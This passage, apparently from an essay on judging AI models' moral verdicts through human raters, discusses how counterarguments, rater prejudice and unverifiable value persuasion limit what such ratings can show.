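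Matched counterarguments reduce this problem but can't remove it. The best objection to the model's verdict may be one that neither the model nor the researchers have found. Raters may also share a prejudice that the model's reasons appeal to. In a society that despised some minority, raters could easily find reasons for treating its members badly more persuasive than equally well-written reasons for treating them well, even after long discussion. Raters may also reject a sound argument because accepting it would mean giving something up, as they might with an argument against eating meat.

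The reason the raters change their minds also matters. If they change their minds about the write-up because they learn that the shop's rules required a warning, they can check the rules, and most would agree that they had missed something relevant. If the model instead convinces them that fairness matters more than family loyalty, they have nothing comparable to check, and a skilled advocate for loyalty might change their minds back.
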